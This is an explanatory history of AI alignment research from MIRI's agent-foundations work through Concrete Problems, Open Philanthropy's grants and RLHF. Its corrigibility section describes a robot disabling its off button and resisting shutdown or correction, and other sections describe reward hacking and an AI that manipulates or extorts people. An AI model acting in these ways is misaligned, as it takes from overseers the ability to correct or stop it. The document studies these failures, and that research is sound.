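Soares and Fallenstein accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but thought it wiser to start early than to develop all the theory at the last minute. Outside experts reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy in 2016, and MIRI later changed course more than once. MIRI's results on three problems are a better guide to what the approach could deliver.

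### Trusting a successor

An advanced AI might design a better AI or rewrite its own code. The safety of the result would then depend on how well the original AI judged its successor. The original cannot predict what the successor will do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The principle rules out the kind of model checking that Diana Gordon used for her rovers.

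The parent therefore has to base its trust in the successor on how the successor reasons. MIRI first studied this for agents that rely on formal proof, since engineers already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Suppose a softbot like Weld and Etzioni's could replace itself with a faster version. Both versions take an action only after proving, in a theory $T$, that the action is safe. $T$ could be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs.

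Write $\Box P$ for the statement "$T$ proves $P$". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

The formula $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that $P$ is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this formula only for statements $P$ that it also proves.

The proof uses a technique of Gödel's to construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent in $T$ to $\Box L \rightarrow P$. If $T$ proves $L$, then it proves $\Box L \rightarrow P$. It also proves $\Box L$, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that $T$ can reproduce, and so it proves $P$. $T$ can carry out this argument itself, so it proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$. Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Then $T$ proves $\Box L \rightarrow P$, which is equivalent to $L$, so it proves $L$. It therefore proves $\Box L$, and from that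 $P$.

The parent softbot runs into the theorem when it tries to approve its successor:

1. From the successor's code, the parent proves that the successor takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. In symbols, $\text{does}(b) \rightarrow \Box\,\text{safe}(b)$.
2. The parent needs to show that whatever the successor does is safe, or $\text{does}(b) \rightarrow \text{safe}(b)$ for every $b$, without knowing which actions the successor will choose.
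3. To get from the one to the other, it needs $\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{safe}(b)$ for every $b$.
4. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves this for every $b$, then $T$ also proves $\text{safe}(b)$ for every $b$, including "delete all the user's files".

A theory that let the parent approve its successor this way would also let it approve any action. If $T$ proves only true statements and some actions are unsafe, the parent cannot complete step 3 and has to reject a successor that is exactly as careful as itself.

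The theorem rules out only this argument for trusting the successor. For example, if the successor could choose only from a short list of commands, the parent could prove each command safe in advance, but the successor could then take only actions its parent had foreseen.

The parent could also use a stronger theory, consisting of $T$ and an extra axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true. It could then approve a successor that reasons in $T$, but that successor could by the same method approve only agents with a still weaker theory. A designer who wanted ten generations would have to start with ten such layers of axioms, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, although it is supposed to be an improvement.

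MIRI's researchers found partial solutions in simplified models, but the general problem remained open. Soares and Fallenstein reported that replacing proofs with probabilities did not solve it, because many of the same obstacles appeared in early systems that combined logic and probability.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar brought this work into formal verification with *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. Kumar was the grantee who planned to build toy agents that prove their own changes safe. They used HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof), to implement a rule that lets the user infer a statement from the fact that it is provable. To avoid contradiction, they had to assume the existence of an infinite set so large that the system's usual axioms cannot prove it exists. This assumption takes the place of the stronger theory. They also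 extended the method towards systems that replace themselves, so verification researchers could now work on the obstacle with their own tools.

Löb's theorem also led to a more encouraging result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied programs that can read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Let $P$ be the statement that two such programs both cooperate. If $P$ is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so $\Box P \rightarrow P$ holds, and $T$ can prove this. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves $P$, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects cannot take advantage of them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

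People building neural networks in 2016 could have used very little of this work. Their networks did not choose actions by searching for proofs, and they judged new versions by testing them. Löb's theorem also did not prevent them from verifying a network with a separate proof tool, since the tool would not have to prove that its own reasoning was sound. The theorem would have mattered to someone who wanted an AI to certify its successors by proof, but nobody was close to building such an AI.

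### Probabilities for unproved statements

An agent will not have time to prove most of what it needs to know. Ordinary probability theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including $1+1=2$. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$, even if it had never computed the digit.

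Garrabrant and colleagues replaced these laws with a standard based on a betting market. Each day the reasoner gives every statement a probability, which serves as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. At a probability of 30%, anyone may buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is a rule for what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far.

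Let $X_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, and $D_n$ the set of statements proved by day $n$. For any assignment $W$ of true and false to all statements, $W(X_1 + \dots + X_n)$ is what the trader's cash and shares would be worth by day $n$ if $W$ were correct. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set of values

$$\{\, W(X_1 + \dots + X_n) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ W \text{ agrees with } D_n \,\}$$

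has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed sum and can make unlimited gains. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means here that the time needed to work out the trades for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), adds that this particular speed limit is not crucial.

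The digits of pi illustrate the criterion. On day $n$, the reasoner must price a share that pays $1 if a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the digit's position grows so quickly with $n$ that the reasoner has no time to compute the digit. Suppose the reasoner always sets the price at 5 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the slow process has settled whether the digit is a 7, and then buys another. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, then 1,000 shares cost $50 and pay out about $100. The reasoner fails the criterion because the trader's profit grows without limit while it never has more than 5 cents in unsettled shares.

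If the price stays at 15 cents, another trader sells 1,000 shares for $150 and pays out about $100. Only prices that approach 10 cents leave nothing to exploit. The reasoner therefore learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim about each new digit, and changes it to 0% or 100% once somebody has computed the digit.

The argument assumes that no efficient method can pick out positions where a 7 is more likely than elsewhere, as Garrabrant and colleagues assumed for pi. If such a method existed, a trader could use it, and the reasoner would have to learn the pattern too. The theorem does not limit how long the learning takes, so the reasoner may hold absurd beliefs for a very long time, as long as it eventually stops.

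Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget and combines their orders into those of one large trader. On day $n$ it finds prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These amounts add up to no more than one dollar, so no trader on the list can make unlimited gains.

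Suitable prices exist only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For example, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" is true at any price under 50 cents and therefore worth a dollar, so traders want to buy it. At 50 cents or more it is false, so they want to sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, they would buy or sell at every price. When they have to switch gradually, there is a price in between at which they do neither, and the reasoner's prices for such statements settle very close to 50 cents.

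The paper lists 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and the program has 12 of them. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it only to be runnable on a computer and impossible to exploit, and proved that the other ten properties follow from these two. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something basic.

One of the 12 properties is relevant to the problem of successors. In the long run, the reasoner learns to trust its later beliefs, which an agent that relies on proof cannot do in general. For example, it may now find a statement unlikely, but on the condition that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%. However, the result covers only the beliefs of one reasoner that thinks for longer. A parent that has to approve a successor with a new design needs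 to know how the successor will act, which the theorem does not show.

Researchers also did not yet know how to make the program concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision, or how to guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors, their name for reasoners that meet the criterion, "are not intended for practical use", but they hoped the idea would lead to practical methods, as earlier idealised theories of prediction had done.

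Neural network researchers could not have run the program on any useful problem, but they could have used the idea of the traders. If a network assigns 40% to a statement and 40% to its negation, a trader can buy a share in each for a total of 80 cents, and one of the two will pay a dollar. The trader does not need to know whether the statement is true or even what it means. A second network could search the first network's answers for such contradictions, which would provide a training signal where nobody knows the right answer. This would not reproduce the theorem's guarantee, because a network can give consistent answers that are all wrong, and the guarantee applies only in the long run against every efficient trader.

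### A robot with an off switch

MIRI called an agent corrigible if it lets its designers correct it or switch it off, and does not try to deceive them or get around them. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong reduced this to the small problem of finding a set of preferences under which an agent shuts down when somebody presses a button, but has no reason to prevent or cause the press.

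Suppose the living-room robot's utility function, the numerical score it tries to maximise, assigns 10 to finishing its job. There is a 50% chance that the owner will press the off button halfway through, perhaps because the robot is about to shove the dog aside. The robot can leave the button alone, disable it, which lowers its utility by 1, or press it immediately. The designer has to decide what utility the robot gets from being shut down. The table gives the expected utility of each of the robot's options for three possible values.

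| Robot's choice | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button itself | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If shutdown is worth 0, the robot disables the button because it can't finish the job once it is switched off. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this. If shutdown is worth 20, the robot switches itself off instead of working. At exactly 10, it has no reason to disable the button, but it also has no reason to prefer working to pressing the button itself.

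No fixed value for shutdown keeps this balance when the value of the job can change. Suppose the robot finds a better way to do its job, which is now worth 14, while shutdown is still worth 10. Leaving the button alone gives it 12 on average and disabling the button gives it 13, so it disables the button. If the job instead becomes harder and its value drops to 8, the robot does best by pressing the button itself.

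Armstrong's proposal, called utility indifference, was to let the number change as well. If somebody presses the button, the robot receives a compensation that brings its utility up to whatever it would have expected without a press. Write $U$ for the utility from the job and $a$ for the robot's plan. With the compensation, the plan is worth

$$p \cdot E[U \mid \text{no press}, a] + (1-p) \cdot E[U \mid \text{no press}, a] = E[U \mid \text{no press}, a]$$

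where $p$ is the probability that nobody presses the button. Since $p$ cancels out, the robot cannot gain just by making a press more or less likely.

The robot can still gain by choosing when the button is pressed. Suppose a careful plan gives it 10 for certain, while a reckless plan has a 1% chance of giving it 50 and otherwise gives it 0. If the reckless plan fails, the robot can make enough noise that the owner always presses the button. The button then stays unpressed only when the plan succeeds, so the formula gives the reckless plan a value of 50 and the robot chooses it. Burden and colleagues summarise the problem by saying that an indifferent system has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

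The designer could try to define the compensation as what the job would have been worth if nobody had pressed the button after the failure. The reckless plan would then be worth only 0.5, and the robot would prefer the careful one. But this requires the robot to reason correctly about events that did not happen, which Soares and Fallenstein had listed as an unsolved problem in their agenda. Indifference also gives the robot no reason to put an off button on any machine it builds to help with the job, so it will leave the button out if adding it takes effort.

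Other simple fixes did no better. A designer could penalise the agent for deceiving or manipulating people, but Soares and Fallenstein expected a very capable agent to find behaviour that achieved the same thing and fell just outside the definitions. A designer could also make the agent uncertain about its goals and have it learn them from people. The agent would then accept new information about its goals, but would still resist if the designers found the learning method flawed and tried to replace it. The paper on corrigibility ended without a set of preferences that met all its requirements.

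Of the three problems, this is the one a builder of neural networks could most easily have used. In reinforcement learning the designer writes the reward, and many systems also learn to estimate how much reward is still to come. The designer could give the system that estimated amount as reward whenever somebody interrupted it, which would be a rough form of Armstrong's compensation. A builder could also base an experiment on the table by putting an off button in a simulated room and counting how often a trained robot disables it under different rewards.

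The theory could not have predicted the outcome, because it describes an agent that maximises a known utility function. A trained network may or may not act to maximise its reward in situations that were not in its training. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent agents known, do not obviously maximise a utility function either.

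## The turn to machine-learning safety, 2016 to 2018

MIRI had started from an ideal agent and hoped that its results would eventually apply to real machines. In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley started instead from the learning systems that people were already building. One of them, Chris Olah, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) and wanted to ground the discussion in real machine-learning research.

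### The cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought researchers could discuss accidents without imagining a superintelligent machine, and that such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They used the example of an office-cleaning robot to describe five ways in which a design could go wrong.

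| Problem | What the robot does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | The reward leaves out things the designer cares about |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | The reward has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throws away somebody's phone | Asking people about every object would take too long |
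| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | The robot learns by trying things out |
| Distributional shift | Uses harsh factory cleaning materials in the office | The office differs from the places where it trained |

Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments, many of them small, for every problem. In one experiment on scalable oversight, a program would practise balancing a pole but see its reward in only a random 10% of its attempts, and the researchers would check whether it still learned nearly as fast as when it saw every reward. Work on this problem soon led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs.

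Soares and Fallenstein had already used the evolved radio circuit to argue for starting with theory. Amodei and colleagues cited the same circuit as a case of reward hacking, but they thought the existing work on reward hacking was too theoretical. They proposed building simulated worlds in which agents could fool their own sensors, and testing remedies in them. Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, was working on a 2015 Future of Life Institute grant that he had won with a proposal for theoretical research on agents.

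### From protected files to a penalty

Amodei and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni's softbot paper. The softbot had a list of each command's effects and a list of conditions to protect, but a reinforcement learner may have neither. Its designer influences it mostly through the reward, so Amodei and colleagues restated the problem of side effects as a fault in the reward function.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for carrying a box across a room and loses 0.1 for every second it takes. The straight route takes 10 seconds and knocks over a vase, while a detour takes 15 seconds. The straight route scores 9 and the detour 8.5, so the robot learns to break the vase. The designer could subtract points for the vase, but there are also sockets to short out and walls to scratch, and nobody can list everything. A more general remedy is to subtract points for any change to the surroundings. In symbols, the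 reward becomes roughly

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \, d(s, s_{\text{base}})$$

where $s$ is the state of the room, $s_{\text{base}}$ is a state to compare it with, $d$ measures how different the two are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference matters. If a broken vase costs 2 points, the straight route scores only 7 and the robot takes the detour. (The box's own move costs the same on both routes.)

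The hard part is choosing $s_{\text{base}}$ and $d$. If the designer compares the room with how it looked at the start, the robot also loses points when its owner comes in and moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop the owner. The designer can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The owner would have moved the chair anyway, so the robot loses no points for it. But standing still can also do damage, for example if the robot is holding something heavy. And $d$ depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it only includes the fact that the fan is on.

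Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing a robot for its power to change things, whether or not it uses that power. One existing measure, empowerment, is how much information an agent's actions can pass to the future state of the world. By this measure, a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A robot with such a penalty might also smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

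The penalty avoids two limitations of the 1994 method. It can protect a wine glass that nobody listed, as long as $d$ registers broken glass, and it lets the robot accept a small harm for a large benefit. But it protects the vase less strictly. If there is no detour, the softbot would refuse the order, while this robot would break the vase, because that scores 7 and doing nothing scores 0. The designer also still has to specify some of what matters when choosing $d$. Amodei and colleagues noted in a footnote that side effects seem related to the frame problem, the old difficulty in symbolic AI of stating efficiently what an action leaves unchanged.

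"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system but noted that verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. It described verification as useful for checking parts of a system, such as the code that computes the reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem of side effects into a small computer game based on the puzzle Sokoban. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, but a box is in the way. A separate score, hidden from the agent, deducts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can get it out. Researchers could then compare methods for avoiding side effects by their scores, much as they compared methods for recognising images. In June 2018, Sodhani (2018), a guest blogger for the Future of Life Institute, still considered *Concrete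 Problems* one of the most important pieces on AI safety.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In a November 2016 essay, Christiano argued that alignment research should concentrate on AI built with known methods. He called such AI "prosaic" if people could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can do, would be prosaic at more than 10%. His main evidence was that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of thought.

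Nobody knew how to align such a system, though reinforcement learning could train it to increase an easily calculated number, such as profit. Christiano imagined an automated company trained this way. It would sell cheaper goods, but it would also lobby governments, and extort or manipulate people if that was profitable. The law and its shareholders could control it while it was weak, but perhaps not once it was much more capable than they were. People could agree to use only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage. This helps explain why, as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records, Christiano cared more about building aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, whereas MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

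Christiano disagreed with the many people who thought the problem could wait, either because researchers would know what to do when the time came or because they could do nothing useful until they knew what powerful AI would look like. He argued that if AGI might be prosaic, researchers may already know roughly what it will look like. They did not know details such as the exact design of the network, but these hardly mattered while nobody had a plausible solution for any version. Even if each possible design needed a completely different solution, the loss from not knowing the right design would be limited. If the likeliest design had a one in three chance of being right, researchers who worked on it now would waste their effort two times out of three, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most three times as productive.

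The other view, common at MIRI, was that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, and that people would have to understand intelligence much more deeply before they could build a safe AGI. Christiano thought nobody could be confident of this, because showing that a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible one. He added that if MIRI's researchers were right, strong evidence would be very useful, since AI researchers would probably not change their whole approach without it.

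This is a good argument for working on prosaic alignment, but it is weaker support for Christiano's further claim that it should probably be the field's largest focus. The larger claim depends on rough guesses, such as that an hour of alignment research is perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. *Concrete Problems* had called for experiments, but Christiano thought the most appealing approaches to alignment still needed good ideas before anyone would know which experiments to run, so prosaic alignment began largely as theory about machine learning.

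### MIRI's second agenda

In May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI announced that half of its research team would spend most of their time on a new agenda, which started from the question of what would follow if methods like those of current machine learning led to AGI. In a talk that August, MIRI listed the agenda's working assumptions: future systems might be much like present ones, AGI might arrive within 20 years, and researchers could usefully study how to build an AI that carries out limited tasks.

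*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) presents the full agenda, which has eight topics. Three would keep people involved by having a system detect when its training data do not settle a question, imitate what a person would do, or report on its own actions so that a person can judge them. Such reports would help someone training a program to write original stories, who may not be able to tell from a story whether it was copied. The other five are for systems that people cannot supervise closely, and include measuring side effects, getting a system to stop once it has done well enough, and removing its reasons to resist being switched off.

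MIRI's *New paper* (2016) illustrates two of the topics with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat is food. The robot could be designed to recognise that it does not know and ask, or it could be given a cautious concept of food that excludes every doubtful case, because overlooking some foods does less harm than cooking a pet.

Several of these topics also appear in *Concrete Problems*, and Taylor and colleagues credited conversations with Christiano for some of them. But they wanted much stronger results, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They also required solutions to work for systems far more capable than any that existed. A low failure rate in tests, like the living-room robot's 3 accidents in 10,000 rooms, would not meet this standard.

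MIRI wrote that its original agenda started with the long-term problems that people understood least, because those seemed to need the most work. *Concrete Problems*, in MIRI's account, started with the long-term problems that applied most directly to current systems, because other AI researchers could easily take them up. MIRI's new agenda was somewhere in between. In a strategy update that August, MIRI assigned five researchers to the new agenda and six to the original one, agent foundations. It expected modest progress on the new agenda and advances on agent foundations as important as those of 2015.

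### The 2016 review

While MIRI was dividing its time in this way, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give it. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess and organised an extensive review of five results from 2015 and 2016. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's work with the proof assistant HOL4. The other four, on assigning probabilities to unproved statements, were an unfinished paper by Vadim Kosoy, two papers by Scott Garrabrant and others, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published.

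Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Logical induction was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda was supposed to make AI safer. At the end, the advisers and three Open Philanthropy staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

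The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for the HOL4 paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. They disagreed about Kosoy's paper. Open Philanthropy compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so these were not necessarily MIRI's best. It also wanted to avoid older papers because Christiano might have worked on them.

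The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems of agent foundations was crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Their "strong consensus" was that the work was especially unlikely to help if somebody used deep learning to build transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI was Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgement of the agenda's relevance tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI did them well. The review did not cover the new machine-learning agenda because there was hardly any work to read.

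Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, which had an annual budget of about $2 million, $500,000 for one year. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It said it had not refused altogether because it might have misjudged the research, and because MIRI had explained the alignment problem in detail when almost nobody else was writing about it. It also wanted to promote "intellectual diversity in the field". MIRI was unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people to study how the standard approaches could fail.

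It also believed that safety research works best when closely tied to the latest machine-learning research, so it was concerned that only one member of MIRI's staff, Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience with machine learning.

### Experts with a rival agenda

All four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems*, which came out less than three months before the grant. They were an obvious choice because they understood both machine learning and the reasons for worrying about advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy knew of few people who could judge MIRI's research. Of the four, Christiano had thought about these questions the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work, so he does not seem to have wanted to discredit a competitor.

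But they had also just published a different account of what safety research should be, and Open Philanthropy had said it was interested in funding work on it. Amodei and colleagues had thanked Dewey and the two other staff members behind the decision, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, for helpful discussions of their paper. None of this shows bad faith. People usually choose a line of research because they think it more promising than the alternatives, so their low opinion of an alternative is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

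In an email that MIRI later published, Beckstead explained that the outside reviewers would judge how new, difficult and well argued the results were, while the advisers would judge how much the work could reduce the risks of AI. The outside reviews therefore give independent support to the finding of limited progress, but not to the finding that agent foundations was less useful than other research.

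In 2017, Dewey put the chance that agent foundations would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, assuming researchers developed it fully and did little other alignment research. He was doubtful partly because he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after allowing for other research, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. His confidence in that alternative came largely from Christiano's writing, and he described the advisers' assessment as probably the most important evidence for his view that AI researchers saw little promise in MIRI's work. His estimate is therefore not really independent of the review, though it is more explicit.

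### MIRI's reply

MIRI announced the $500,000 in September 2016 as its largest grant so far, and said in the same post that the published reviews were generally negative. It called most of the criticisms reasonable, but objected mainly that the reviewers had underrated Garrabrant's two papers, which had led directly to logical induction. One paper gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other a way to learn from patterns such as how often a digit of pi is a 7. The simple methods for these two tasks interfered with each other, but logical induction did both.

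Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered the reviewers point by point. One had complained that a method that searches all possible proofs would take exponential time. Soares replied that earlier ideal theories of prediction could not run on any computer, so a very slow program was progress. Another reviewer found gaps in a central proof, and MIRI published clarifications. A third would have preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular reinforcement learning method's tendency to make systems too optimistic about their situations. Soares agreed that this work was valuable, but he expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help.

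He thought advanced AI would almost certainly not reason by formal proof, and he agreed with the advisers that people would probably build it without a deep understanding of how it reasons. He saw two main disagreements. He thought aligning such a system without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers did, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The change he had in mind was as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning. That comparison makes MIRI's task look very difficult, because a small research institute could not supply anything like the chips and data behind deep learning's rise.

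Soares had sent Beckstead his predictions in advance. He gave one of Garrabrant's papers a 60% chance of an indifferent response from an outside reviewer and a 20% chance of a good review. He gave the other paper an 8% chance of a good review. The predictions were fairly accurate, but they do not settle who was right because, as Open Philanthropy pointed out, MIRI had expected unimpressed reviewers whether or not it had made real progress.

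### The grants of 2017

Open Philanthropy had planned to wait two years before looking at MIRI in depth again, but it changed its mind sooner. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) dates the new grant to October 2017. MIRI received $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was about half of MIRI's budget and close to what Open Philanthropy had refused it in 2016.

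The main reason for Open Philanthropy's large grant to MIRI was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not found anyone of similar standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now saw a better case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other safety research. One favourable review is not much evidence about a whole agenda, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged it would not normally make such a grant on that basis alone.

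Open Philanthropy's largest commitment in 2017 was to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. In March, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work with another board member.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its $30 million grant to come from the partnership with OpenAI. It thought safety researchers would need a place in the leading AI organisations, and that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It preferred this kind of influence to supporting any particular line of research because it considered plans more than ten years ahead very unreliable. The grant was eight times the size of MIRI's new one, but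 it was general support for the whole laboratory, so the difference is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy divided its money between theory and experiments.

Amodei and Christiano, two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI, were by then working at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

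## What experiments on neural networks produced, 2017 to 2026

In June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei published an experiment with several colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted to train systems on tasks whose goal nobody knows how to write as a reward, such as scrambling an egg. Their method, RLHF, became a standard part of training chatbots. It is probably the best-known product of empirical ML safety, safety research done by training, testing and inspecting machine-learning systems.

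### Learning a reward from comparisons

Someone who can't write a formula for a good backflip can still tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train two neural networks at the same time. One network, the policy, controlled a simulated robot or played a video game. The other, the reward model, estimated how much a person would like what the policy was doing at each moment. Three processes ran side by side:

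1. The policy acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its weights to increase the estimated reward.
2. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip of each pair.
3. Another algorithm adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices the person had made so far.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the total rewards that the reward model estimates for clips A and B. The predicted probability that the person chooses A is

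$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Training tries to reduce the loss, which is $-\ln P$ of the clip that the person actually chose, added up over all comparisons.

Suppose the living-room robot walks around the vase in clip A and brushes past it in clip B, and the reward model starts with estimates of 1 for A and 2 for B. The predicted probability that the person chooses A is then 0.27. If the person does choose A, the loss is 1.31, and the algorithm reduces it by raising the estimate for A and lowering the one for B. When the estimates reach 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Adding 100 to both estimates would not change the probability or the loss, because they depend only on the difference between the estimates. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so one mistaken choice doesn't distort the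 estimates much.

With this method, the designer doesn't have to mention vases or choose a measure of disturbance as in *Concrete Problems*, but somebody has to see a clip in which a vase is at risk.

Christiano and colleagues first hid the real reward from simulated robots in eight tasks. With about 700 human choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each. In the racing game Enduro, the policy beat a standard algorithm that saw the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no existing reward, with 900 choices in less than an hour.

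In one variant that failed, a program that knew the real score made the comparisons instead of a person, and it made them all at the start of training. The policy for Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. This was reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had described a year earlier, but here the policy exploited a flaw in a learned reward. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy's behaviour changed.

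Most of the ideas in Christiano and colleagues' method were old. Its formula follows a model of pairwise comparison that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and it works much like Elo ratings in chess. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote in 2000 about inferring a reward from behaviour. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework in which a person and a robot play a game whose aim is to maximise the person's reward. Riad Akrour and others had used the same basic procedure in 2012, on small problems with hand-designed features.

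A researcher could have learned without a neural network that comparisons can replace a written reward. Finding out whether the method would still work with deep networks and complicated tasks, and how much it would cost, took an experiment. For an Atari game, the method cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

### From backflips to instructions

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, to predict the next piece of text on web pages, not to do what users asked. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

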